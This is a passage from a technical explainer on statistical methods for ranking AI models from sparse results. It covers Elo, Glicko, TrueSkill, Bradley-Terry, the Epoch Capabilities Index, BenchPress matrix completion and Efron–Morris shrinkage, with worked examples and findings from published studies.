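The difference is in how Elo finds the ratings. It doesn't search for the numbers that best fit all the results. After each contest it adjusts the two players' ratings and moves on:

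$$R_i' = R_i + K\,(S - p_{ij})$$

Here $S$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a draw. The step size $K$ controls how far a result moves a rating. If the four systems start at 1500 and $K$ is 32, A has a 50% chance against B, so its win raises its rating by $32 \times 0.5 = 16$ points and lowers B's by 16.

The order of contests affects the final ratings, even though the results are the same each time:

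| Order of contests | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B, B–C, C–D | 1516.0 | 1500.7 | 1500.0 | 1483.2 |
| C–D, B–C, A–B | 1516.8 | 1500.0 | 1499.3 | 1484.0 |
| B–C, A–B, C–D | 1516.7 | 1499.3 | 1500.7 | 1483.3 |

In the third row, C ranks above B, although B beat C. B had gained 16 points from beating C before it lost to A, so Elo counted the loss as a mild upset and deducted almost 17. C had lost 16 points before it beat D, so it gained almost 17. The first row shows another weakness, which is that A beat B when B was still rated 1500, and B's later results don't change the points A gained.

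The step size matters more than the order here. With $K = 4$, the first sequence gives A a 51% chance against D. With $K = 32$ it is 55%, and with $K = 64$ it is 60%. A small step limits the effect of flukes on established players' ratings, but a newcomer then needs many contests to reach its proper rating. A large step gets the newcomer there faster but makes everyone else's rating fluctuate more. With only three contests, $K$ acts as an implicit prior.

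### Glicko and TrueSkill

Glickman (2000) writes in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* that Elo's fundamental weakness is that it treats all ratings as equally precise. Chess organisations had dealt with this through special rules. The internet chess server FICS used to label players with fewer than 20 games "provisional" and rate them with a separate formula, according to its help page *Vek-splanation of the Glicko Ratings System*. US Chess (2025) still has a special formula for unrated players, and calculates an "effective" number of past games that reflects how uncertain a rating is.

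Glickman's first system, Glicko, gives each player a second number, the *rating deviation*. It works like a standard error, and it gets smaller as a player has more games. With rating $R_i$ and deviation $\sigma_i$, the update is

$$R_i' = R_i + \frac{q}{1/\sigma_i^2 + 1/d^2} \sum_j g(\sigma_j)\,(S_{ij} - p_{ij}), \qquad \sigma_i' = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/\sigma_i^2 + 1/d^2}}$$

The constant $q = \ln(10)/400$ converts to the Elo scale. The factor $g(\sigma_j) = 1/\sqrt{1 + 3q^2\sigma_j^2/\pi^2}$ reduces the weight of a result against an opponent whose rating is uncertain and brings the predicted chance $p_{ij}$ closer to 50%. The term $1/d^2 = q^2 \sum_j g(\sigma_j)^2 p_{ij}(1 - p_{ij})$ measures how much information the new contests give about system $i$'s rating.

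For example, suppose a newcomer and an established player are both rated 1500, but the newcomer has a deviation of 350, the usual starting value, and the established player has a deviation of 50. If the newcomer wins, Glicko raises its rating by 175 points and lowers its opponent's by only 5, because the newcomer's rating was less certain. The newcomer's deviation also falls to 248. Elo with $K = 32$ would change both ratings by 16 points.

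Glicko normally calculates new ratings from a whole batch of contests at once, using the ratings from before the batch. If the four systems all start at 1500 with a deviation of 350, A ends at 1662, B and C at 1500, and D at 1338. A's deviation is 290, so its 95% interval runs from about 1090 to 2230. Because this interval is so wide, A's lead is only weak evidence that it should rank first.

Glicko also uses a prior. *Rating formulae for ICCF system 2025* (2025), which documents a rating system for correspondence chess that draws on Glicko, describes the prior as a normal distribution centred on the player's rating, with the rating deviation as its standard deviation. The system then takes one step towards the posterior mode instead of finding it exactly. A Glicko newcomer starts with a deviation of 350, which is a standard deviation of about 2 on the Bradley-Terry scale, roughly the same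 as the wider prior in the Bradley-Terry example.

TrueSkill, which Ralf Herbrich and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2006, also gives each player two numbers: an estimated skill $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$. It assumes that a player's performance in any one contest is their skill plus random noise with standard deviation $\beta$, and that the better performance wins. After a contest without a draw, the winner's estimate changes by

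$$\mu_w' = \mu_w + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{c}\,v\!\left(\frac{\mu_w - \mu_l}{c}\right), \qquad c^2 = 2\beta^2 + \sigma_w^2 + \sigma_l^2$$

The subscripts mark the winner and the loser. The function $v$ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, divided by the area under the curve to the left of that point, so it is large when the winner was expected to lose. The loser's estimate falls by the same expression with $\sigma_l^2$ in place of $\sigma_w^2$, and both uncertainties shrink. At the usual settings, players start with a skill of 25 and an uncertainty of 8.3. After A beats B, A's skill rises to 29.2 and its uncertainty falls to 7.2.

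Leaderboards often sort players by $\mu - 3\sigma$, a low estimate that a player's true skill very probably exceeds. A newcomer starts at 0 on this scale, and A's win raises its score to 7.6. The rule keeps a system from taking first place after a few lucky wins, though it can rank a very strong newcomer too low for a while.

The table compares the ratings from all these methods. The Massey row assumes each win was by 1 point, and the Elo and TrueSkill rows process the results in the order A–B, B–C, C–D.

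| Method | A | B | C | D | Chance that A beats D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win percentage | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% | Not given |
| Colley | 0.679 | 0.536 | 0.464 | 0.321 | Not given |
| Massey | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | Not given |
| Bradley-Terry, no prior | No finite rating | No finite rating | No finite rating | No finite rating | Approaches 100% |
| Bradley-Terry, standard normal prior | 0.41 | 0.06 | −0.06 | −0.41 | 70% |
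| Elo, $K = 32$ | 1516.0 | 1500.7 | 1500.0 | 1483.2 | 55% |
| Glicko | 1662 | 1500 | 1500 | 1338 | 76% |
| TrueSkill | 29.2 | 25.0 | 23.6 | 18.7 | 82% |

Every method that gives finite ratings ranks A first and D last, but A's estimated chance of beating D ranges from 55% to 82%. Nearly all of that range comes from the methods' settings rather than the three results, and people chose those settings for chess players and video gamers.

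*Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (Cao and Zhao, 2025) describes a benchmark built from debates between AI models. One model defends the official answer to an exam question, another argues for a different answer, and a third judges without knowing which is correct. Cao and Zhao tried Elo, Bradley-Terry and TrueSkill on 5,500 debates between eleven models, and chose TrueSkill because it worked well on partial data. A new model debates only some of the reference models, so the benchmark will usually have only partial data.

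They also suggest a way to choose the opponents. The win rates between their models gave a nearly consistent ranking, with one marginal exception among 55 pairs. A new model could therefore first face the reference model in the middle of the ranking, then a stronger or weaker one depending on the result, halving the remaining range each time. This would place it among eleven models in about four steps. But each step in their data consists of 100 debates. With a single contest per step, one fluke near the start would put the new model in the wrong half of the ranking.

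### Why Arena replaced Elo

Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a site created by the research group LMSYS. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) presented a first leaderboard, computed with Elo from about a week of votes. That December, with over 130,000 votes on more than 40 models, LMSYS announced a move to Bradley-Terry, which it said gave much more stable ratings and precise confidence intervals.

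Elo ratings were unstable partly because they depend on the order of votes. The blogger bryanyzhu recalls an Arena demonstration in which recalculating Elo with the votes in reverse order shifted the ratings substantially. Giving recent games more weight makes sense for chess players, who may have improved, but a released model normally stays the same, so the order of votes carries no information about it. Bradley-Terry uses all the votes at once, so their order doesn't affect the ratings.

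Elo's running score never converges to the true rating, however many votes are collected, while the score computed from all the data does, provided that a true rating exists (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024, *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*). With a fixed $K$, the millionth vote can move a rating as much as the first, so the Elo score keeps fluctuating around the true rating.

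The change had a drawback for new models, which start on Arena with few votes. Without a prior, Bradley-Terry overrates a model that has won nearly all of a few contests, as it did with A.

### The Michigan comparison

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) compared Elo, Bradley-Terry, Glicko and a Markov chain method on the same votes. In the Markov chain method, a hypothetical walker repeatedly picks a random match and usually moves to the winner. The models it visits more often rank higher.

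The data came from Arena, which had 244,978 votes on 57 models, and SLAM, which had 2,858 votes on 11 models. The number of matches per model varied widely in Arena, from 954 to 30,416, but only from 501 to 529 in SLAM.

In one test, the researchers took sets of three models in which the first usually beat the second and the second usually beat the third, and counted how often the final ranking kept all three in that order. In another, they computed ratings from 75% of the matches and used them to predict how many of the remaining matches each model would win against each opponent. They scored these predictions with F1, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect.

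| Method | Order kept, Arena | Order kept, SLAM | F1, Arena | F1, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

When every model has played about equally often, the choice of method makes little difference to the predictions. On SLAM, even ranking by win rate correlates at 0.91 or more with the rankings from all four methods. The methods differ more on Arena's uneven data, where Bradley-Terry is best at keeping the order and Elo is best at predicting.

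Daynauth and colleagues nevertheless advise against Elo because its results depend so much on $K$. The best $K$ for these votes was below the usual 32, and some models kept changing places even after the researchers averaged the ratings over more than 1,000 random orders. They recommend Glicko for large, uneven data and Bradley-Terry for most other cases. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips*, the university's own summary, says that Glicko tends to be the most consistent and that Bradley-Terry can make a newer model look stronger than it is.

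That warning is sound, but the experiment only weakly supports it. The least-tested model on Arena had 954 matches, so roughly 700 remained for fitting even with a quarter set aside. The explanation for Bradley-Terry's lower F1 isn't fully convincing either. Daynauth and colleagues blame lopsided records such as GPT-4 Turbo's 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses, which they say cause the method to overestimate strong models. But fitting Bradley-Terry by maximum likelihood makes each model's expected wins equal its actual wins in the fitted data, so the method can overestimate GPT-4 Turbo against some opponents in that data only if it underestimates it against others. The F1 figures average over pairs of models, so a pair that met a few times counts as much as one that met thousands of times, which may explain part of the gap.

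An analyst with five or ten results per model should probably heed the warning about newcomers and ignore the F1 scores. Glicko stops an unbeaten newcomer from getting an absurdly high rating, and so does Bradley-Terry with a prior, which also gives the same ratings regardless of the order of the contests.

### Is one number per system enough?

Bradley-Terry and related models assume that a single number captures everything about a system that affects its chance of winning. This implies a testable relationship between win rates. If A beats B 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If B also beats C 60% of the time, the odds of A beating C must be $1.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25$ to 1, or 69%, whether or not A and C have been compared directly. Ranking from few results depends on this rule because it lets a chain of opponents replace a direct comparison.

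Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested the rule in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, using 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024. They suspected that it would fail for closely related models, such as two versions of the same model. Unrelated models differ in many ways, and voters' tastes vary, but near-copies share most of their strengths and faults. Voters therefore compare near-copies on the few details that differ, so the better one should win more often than the ratings imply.

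To measure this, they added a multiplier $k$ to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$\ln \frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = k\,(s_i - s_j)$$

For unrelated models, $k$ is 1. The estimate was 1.37 for two versions of one model (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for models of different sizes from the same generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%.

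A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted 55% into 57%, and 70% into 76%, which is a smaller change than it may sound. The multiplier also depends on how the analyst treats ties, which make up 44% of votes between two versions and 35% of votes between unrelated models. The figure of 1.37 excludes ties. Counting them as half a win for each side, as Arena does, lowers the multiplier to 1.19. In a smaller set of votes from 2025, the multiplier for versions was 1.24, but that estimate was too imprecise to settle much by itself.

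Correcting for the effect hardly changes the leaderboard. The rank correlation between the corrected and original orders is 0.9999, no model moves more than 3 places, and no two related models swap places. About 89% of the votes are between unrelated models, and those votes largely determine the ratings. Bakshi and colleagues also tried statistical models that allow for cycles, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. These predicted new votes barely better than plain Bradley-Terry. One number per system is therefore good enough for ranking Arena's models.

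A rating computed from head-to-head results is less reliable for deciding whether to upgrade to a new version. In late November, GPT-6.2 Astra was 3 rating points behind GPT-6 Astra on Arena's front-end table, which implies that the new version beats the old one 49.6% of the time. Almost all the evidence for that figure could come from votes comparing the two versions with other companies' models. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, estimates of the win rate between two versions that relied on such indirect votes were off by about 2.5 percentage points, no matter how many votes were used. About 260 direct votes between the two versions reduced the error to about 3 percentage points, and it keeps shrinking with more direct votes.

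## Putting scores from different benchmarks on one scale

Most of what people know about a new model comes from benchmark scores, not contests. Averaging each model's available scores works only if every model took the same tests.

Averaging raw scores can misrank models that took different benchmarks. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, at medium reasoning effort, at 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath. These scores average 48.5%. A hypothetical second model that scored 50% on OTIS Mock AIME and never took FrontierMath would average 50% and rank above GPT-5 mini, despite scoring 28 points lower on the only test both models took. If GPT-5 mini had taken only FrontierMath, its average would be 19%.

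An analyst could compare models only on the benchmarks they share, but a dozen models may have none in common. The analyst could instead subtract the benchmark's average from each score. That helps a little, but the strength-of-schedule problem comes up again, with benchmarks in place of opponents. Developers tend to run the hardest tests on their strongest models, so a model has to be better to get an average score on a hard test than on an easy one.

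In an early treatment of missing scores, *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023) use only the order of the systems on each benchmark. They consider every complete order that agrees with the observed one. If A beat B on a test that C skipped, the possible orders are CAB, ACB and ABC, so C gets a one in three chance of beating A and a two in three chance of beating B. They combine the benchmarks with the Borda count, an election rule that gives a candidate points for every rival it ranks above. Taking a hard benchmark no longer lowers a model's ranking just because scores on it are low. But C is placed near the middle on the test it skipped, regardless of its other results, so a weak model can gain by skipping a test that only strong models took.

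### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate the difficulty of every benchmark at the same time as the capability of every model. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The formula comes from item response theory, which was developed so that examiners could compare students who had taken different exams:

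$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. The *sigmoid* function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The formula is Bradley-Terry with a benchmark as the opponent, plus a slope that controls how quickly scores rise with capability. The slope is steeper when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard than when they range from easy to hard.

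Ho and colleagues used Epoch AI's test results and scores from outside sources. They dropped every model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, because the method relies on models that link the benchmarks. That left 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, which fill about 19% of the score matrix. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together to minimize the total squared gap between predicted and actual scores. A small penalty on large values acts as a weak prior.

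Many sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes fit the scores equally well. For example, the predicted scores stay the same if we add 1 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by giving one benchmark, an older test of common sense called WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, o3 has 2.51 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 a year, and the top ten were within about 0.2 of each other, which is only a few months of progress at that rate.

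### Turning a score into a capability

Epoch AI's current scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the parameters of two benchmarks that are equally difficult, at 145.4, but have different slopes. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. Solving the formula for capability gives

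$$C_m = D_b + \frac{1}{\alpha_b} \ln\frac{s}{1 - s}$$

where $s$ is the score as a fraction. Say model A took only ARC-AGI and scored 65%, while model B took only WeirdML and scored 62%. Their capabilities are

$$C_A = 145.4 + \frac{\ln(0.65/0.35)}{0.21} \approx 148.3, \qquad C_B = 145.4 + \frac{\ln(0.62/0.38)}{0.08} \approx 151.5$$

B ranks above A, although its score is lower and the two tests are equally difficult. Scores rise more slowly with capability on WeirdML than on ARC-AGI, so a system's capability must exceed the benchmark's difficulty by more to score 62% on WeirdML than to score 65% on ARC-AGI.

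B's rating is also less precise. If each score could be off by 5 points, A's capability is between 147.3 and 149.4, and B's is between 148.9 and 154.3. The two ranges overlap, so B may not be more capable than A. When a model has several scores, the program finds the capability that best matches all of them.

Near a benchmark's ceiling, the same difference in score corresponds to a larger difference in capability. Going from 50% to 55% on ARC-AGI corresponds to about 1 point of capability, but going from 90% to 95% corresponds to 3.6. A few faulty questions can therefore have a large effect on the rating of a model that gets nearly everything right.

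### How well one number fits

Ho and colleagues checked their scale against METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models that METR had measured, and kept the rest for validation. The line had an $R^2$ of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than guessing the average. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, gives 0.75 when used alone, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data is 0.62. FrontierMath gives 0.97, but from only about ten models.

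This supports combining benchmarks, but it is weaker evidence about the order of closely matched models. Capabilities and time horizons both rose a lot over the period, so even a rough measure would rank the old models below the new ones.

The formula also predicts scores well on most benchmarks with more than 40 scores, where the average $R^2$ is 0.81, though it fits some benchmarks badly. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the predicted score is too high for Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, a multimodal test, Gemini models do better than predicted and several Claude models do worse. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code, and Google DeepMind more for multimodal tasks.

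The choice of benchmarks also affects the ratings. Splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its weight without adding any new results. When a model has several scores on one benchmark under different settings, Ho and colleagues keep the highest, which favours models that people have tested more often. They also think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, since few models do well on those benchmarks yet. If so, a new model with one good score on such a benchmark could get too high a rating.

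Developers may train their models for the benchmarks they like to report. To test this, Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities separately from benchmarks that major developers report and from benchmarks that none of them report. The estimates were 0.12 higher on the reported benchmarks, nearly as much as the gap between o3 and GPT-5, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences that large. Even a real boost would change the ranking only if some models gained more than others.

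### The current index and its uncertainty

Epoch AI has since replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible values for each model's capability. Epoch AI reports the average of those values and a *90% credible interval*, which has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model's assumptions are right. The prior for capability is flat over a wide range and does not depend on the developer, the release date or the computing power used. The program estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark from the data.

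The entry rule is also stricter. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end give little information about its position. According to the formulas in *Methodology*, a score of 95% locates a model less than half as precisely as a score of 50% on the same benchmark. A qualifying model keeps all its scores, including those outside this range. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives the current coverage as 264 models and 59 benchmarks.

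Epoch AI gives these values for four models that were among the best when they came out:

| Model | Released | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6 to 147.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |

The data clearly separate o1 from o1-mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval overlaps both o1's and o3's, so its place between them is less certain. Epoch AI fixes the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so those two scores have no uncertainty, and the intervals describe each other model's position relative to them.

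Because the program fits everything together, new results can change a model's rating even if nobody has retested that model. Here too, ratings should be compared only within the same edition. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may choose which scores to publish, so it runs its own tests and collects independent leaderboards to reduce the effect of this selection.

### BenchPress

The index reduces a model's results to one number. *Matrix completion* keeps the score matrix and predicts its empty cells from the pattern in the filled ones, much as a film service predicts a viewer's ratings of films they haven't seen. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) describes one such system, BenchPress.

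The data behind BenchPress started as public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks, which filled only 7.6% of the model-by-benchmark table. Merging near-duplicates and then keeping only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8 left 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores, which filled 23.3% of the smaller table. The scores come from many harnesses and settings, so a controlled test could give a different result from BenchPress's prediction.

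BenchPress fills the empty cells in five steps:

1. Convert each percentage $s$ to its *logit*, $\ln(s/(100 - s))$. This reverses the sigmoid and spreads out scores near the floor and ceiling. A score of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6.
2. Put the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation.
3. Make a first guess for each cell from the model's average and the benchmark's average.
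4. Add a correction for the kinds of test on which the model does unusually well or badly.
5. Reverse the first two steps to get a percentage.

Steps 3 and 4 together give

$$\hat{x}_{mb} = \bar{x} + (\bar{x}_m - \bar{x}) + (\bar{x}_b - \bar{x}) + u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of all the filled cells, $\bar{x}_m$ is the model's average and $\bar{x}_b$ is the benchmark's. The correction uses two numbers for the model, $u_{m1}$ and $u_{m2}$, and two for the benchmark, $v_{b1}$ and $v_{b2}$. It has *rank* 2 because it is the sum of two such products. To find the numbers, the program holds the benchmarks' values fixed and solves for the models', then does the reverse, and repeats. A penalty keeps the values small when there is little data.

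For example, suppose a benchmark's logits have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a model's standardised average is 0.8. If the overall average is 0, the first prediction is a logit of 0.8, or a score of 69%. If the model's two numbers are 0.5 and −0.3 and the benchmark's are 0.4 and −0.6, the correction is $0.5 \times 0.4 + (-0.3) \times (-0.6) = 0.38$. This raises the predicted logit to 1.18, or a score of 76%.

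Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that two numbers largely determine a model's scores, though BenchPress uses three for each model, its average and the two in the correction. Their best evidence for rank 2 comes from hiding known scores and predicting them with a simpler completion method, which had the lowest error at rank 2. They also examined blocks of the matrix with no empty cells, in which two factors explained more than 90% of the variation. But these blocks are small. One has 42 models and only 4 benchmarks, and another has 13 benchmarks and only 6 models, so neither could have many factors.

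### How accurate the predictions are

In the main test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid a random half of each model's scores and predicted them from the rest of the data, with a median error of 4.6 points. GPT-5.5 did about as well, with a median error of 4.7 points, when it was given scores from five similar models without any names. With the real names, its error fell to 3.5 points, but it may have memorized some of the published scores.

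For a ranking, the order of the models matters more than the size of the errors in their predicted scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos checked whether the completed matrix correctly ordered pairs of models on the same benchmark when at least one of the two scores was hidden.

| Pairs included | Correct order | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs except ties | 83.8% | 589,830 |
| At least 1 point apart | 86.3% | 561,283 |
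| At least 2 points apart | 88.0% | 531,498 |
| At least 5 points apart | 92.1% | 454,090 |

More than three-quarters of the pairs are at least 5 points apart, and many of these are easy to order because they compare a recent flagship with a small or old model. Which model leads depends on the remaining, closer pairs. If the published percentages applied to all pairs pooled together, BenchPress would get only about 56% of the closer pairs right, barely better than chance. That figure is rough because the published percentages are medians across benchmarks.

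### Which tests to run first

A tester with a small budget could run a few benchmarks, called *probes*, and predict the scores on the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a probe set one benchmark at a time, always adding the one that most reduced the overall error. Their best five were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions), Codeforces (competitive programming), MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) and ARC-AGI-1, with a median error of 3.93 points. A cheaper set, consisting of GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot, MATH-500 and AIME 2026, had an error of 4.55 points. Both sets gave better predictions than random sets of five.

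The errors would probably be higher for a new model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the probes using the same matrix they used to measure the errors, and they counted every probe score as a prediction with zero error. They advise repeating the probe selection whenever the matrix changes.

The test of BenchPress on new releases is closer to what someone ranking a new model needs. It covers 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1, each with more than 20 known scores. For each model, BenchPress could use only the scores of models released earlier, plus one, five or ten of the new model's own scores, picked at random. The typical model's median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

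Here too, the known scores count as zero error, which distorts the median more as their number grows. Suppose a model has 30 scores and ten are known. A third of the errors are then zero, so only about a quarter of the real predictions have errors at or below the reported median. The typical error on an unseen score would be larger than 2.57 points. With one known score the distortion is tiny, so 9.20 is close to the real figure. Much of the improvement from one known score to five is probably real, but the test exaggerates the benefit of going from five to ten.

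### General ability and special strengths

One reason to use only one or two numbers per model is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos analysed their completed matrix, all 133 benchmarks contributed to the main factor in the same direction and by broadly similar amounts. Filling in the matrix could have created some of that agreement, so they checked the factor against the published scores alone, and scores on 131 of the 133 benchmarks still rose with it. With only five results for a new model, estimating a separate strength for every field would mostly fit noise.

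The second factor has little to do with overall strength. It separates coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web research. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is at one end and the much stronger GPT-5.4 is near the other. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the index, with most generations of Claude doing better on software engineering than their general ratings imply. Claude's shortfall in mathematics may be shrinking, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are within 1 point of their general ratings there.

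A buyer who wants a programming model can use a narrower index. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch AI keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from its general index, then re-estimates each model's capability from its scores in one field. A model with a mathematics rating of 160 and a general rating of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model rated 160 overall. Two benchmarks in the field are enough for a rating, so a narrow index is usable early, but one unusual result then has a large effect.

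The general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 to produce a cybersecurity version. A regulator could learn little about a model's hacking ability from its general rating if the developer had trained it specifically for hacking. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models can get low general ratings despite being very capable in their own field.

Refusals like those on GDPx's biology tasks can also make a prediction wrong. BenchPress would estimate a model's biology score from its other scores, and the estimate could easily be too high if the model refuses biology tasks. A regulator might still find the estimate useful as a rough guide to what the model knows.

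### When to leave a predicted score out

Predicting a model's missing scores adds no new evidence about the model. Suppose an analyst has five scores for a new model, predicts the other 128 and averages them all. Filling in the missing scores removes the bias from having taken harder or easier tests. But if the analyst computes the standard error as if all 133 scores were measurements, it will be about five times too small, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of results. The uncertainty should reflect five results, plus the error in the predictions.

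Predicted scores shouldn't decide which of two models ranks higher when they are within about 5 points of each other on a benchmark. They also shouldn't be used to rank a model on one specialized skill unless it has measured scores in that field. Nor should they be used to decide whether a model meets a pass mark, such as a minimum score for a medical product, because a prediction can't show that a particular model meets it.

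The accuracy of a predicted score depends on how much related data there is. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested this by removing parts of the matrix of model and benchmark scores. Errors grew when they hid more of the target model's own scores, more of the target benchmark's scores, or the models and benchmarks most similar to the targets. Errors also grew when the matrix contained only older models, so predictions for a model stronger than all earlier ones may be less reliable. Hiding benchmarks on the same topic made no clear difference, so a mathematics score may be easier to predict from a science test that ranks models similarly than from another mathematics test.

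Zeng and Papailiopoulos also trained a small program to estimate how far off each prediction likely is, based on the amount of related data and the disagreement between several prediction methods. The 20% of predictions with the lowest estimated error had a median actual error of 1.83 points, and the lowest 60% had a median of 3.10. An analyst could limit the predictions in a ranking to that first group and label them as predictions.

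The others can still help a tester decide what to run next. If two models have similar ratings, the best choice is a benchmark with a steep slope on which both should score near 50%, because a real difference in capability will produce the largest gap there.

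## Using what was known before the first results

A prior, such as one based on a new model's predecessor, helps most in the first days after a release, when the model has few results of its own. It makes ratings more accurate on average but less accurate for some models, because each rating then depends partly on other models' results.

### Regression to the mean

An early score reflects both strength and luck. The systems at the top of an early table have usually had more good luck than bad, and since that luck is unlikely to repeat, their later scores tend to be lower. Scores at the bottom tend to rise for the opposite reason. This is called *regression to the mean*. Shrinkage allows for it in advance by moving each estimate part of the way toward a prior, which in the simplest case is the group average.

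Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tried this on baseball. They took the batting averages (the share of at-bats that end in a hit) of 18 major-league players after the first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season, and used them to predict each player's average for the rest of the season. They first converted the averages to a scale on which luck gives every player's result a variance of about 1. Then they pulled each result $X_i$ toward the group average $\bar{X}$:

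$$\hat{\theta}_i = \bar{X} + \left(1 - \frac{k - 3}{V}\right)(X_i - \bar{X})$$

Here $k$ is the number of players and $V$ is the sum of the squared distances between the results and their average. If all 18 players had been equally good, luck alone would have made $V$ about 17. It was about 19, so nearly all the differences between their results could have been luck. The formula therefore kept only 21% of each player's distance from the average.

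| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunken estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Santo | .244 | .259 | .269 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 |

On the converted scale, the raw averages had a total squared error of 17.56 and the shrunken ones 5.01. Shrinkage gave the better prediction for 15 of the 18 players.

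Clemente was one of the three exceptions. Efron and Morris had included him as a hard case because his other seasons showed he was an exceptional hitter. They also tried versions that limit how far an estimate can move from the raw average. With a limit of 0.68 standard errors, Clemente's estimate was .351, almost exactly right, but the total error for all 18 players rose to 5.8. With a slightly looser limit, his estimate was .334 and the total error fell to 4.5, the lowest of any version.

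In a later popular account, Efron and Morris (1977) explain that with three or more players, this method has a lower expected total squared error than the raw averages, whatever the players' true abilities are. It can still increase the error for an individual player. In the worst case, the expected squared error for one unusual player is 4.6 times what it would be with his raw average.

Shrinkage didn't change the order of the 18 players, because they all had the same number of at-bats and the same prior. It can change a ranking when some systems have more results than others. The 1975 paper also estimates rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest measured rate was 29% above the expected level, with a standard error of 30 points, and shrinkage moved it down to 12th. The next city was 21% above, with a standard error of only 4 points,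 and moved up to first. A model that leads a table based on only 20 questions could drop for much the same reason.

### Weighing the prior against the results

An analyst who knows something about each system can give each one its own prior. Suppose the prior for a new model is a rating of $r_0$ with standard deviation $\tau$, and its early results alone give a rating of $x$ with standard error $s$. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, the best combined estimate weights each number by its *precision*, which is 1 divided by its squared uncertainty:

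$$\hat{r} = \frac{r_0/\tau^2 + x/s^2}{1/\tau^2 + 1/s^2}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/\tau^2 + 1/s^2}}$$

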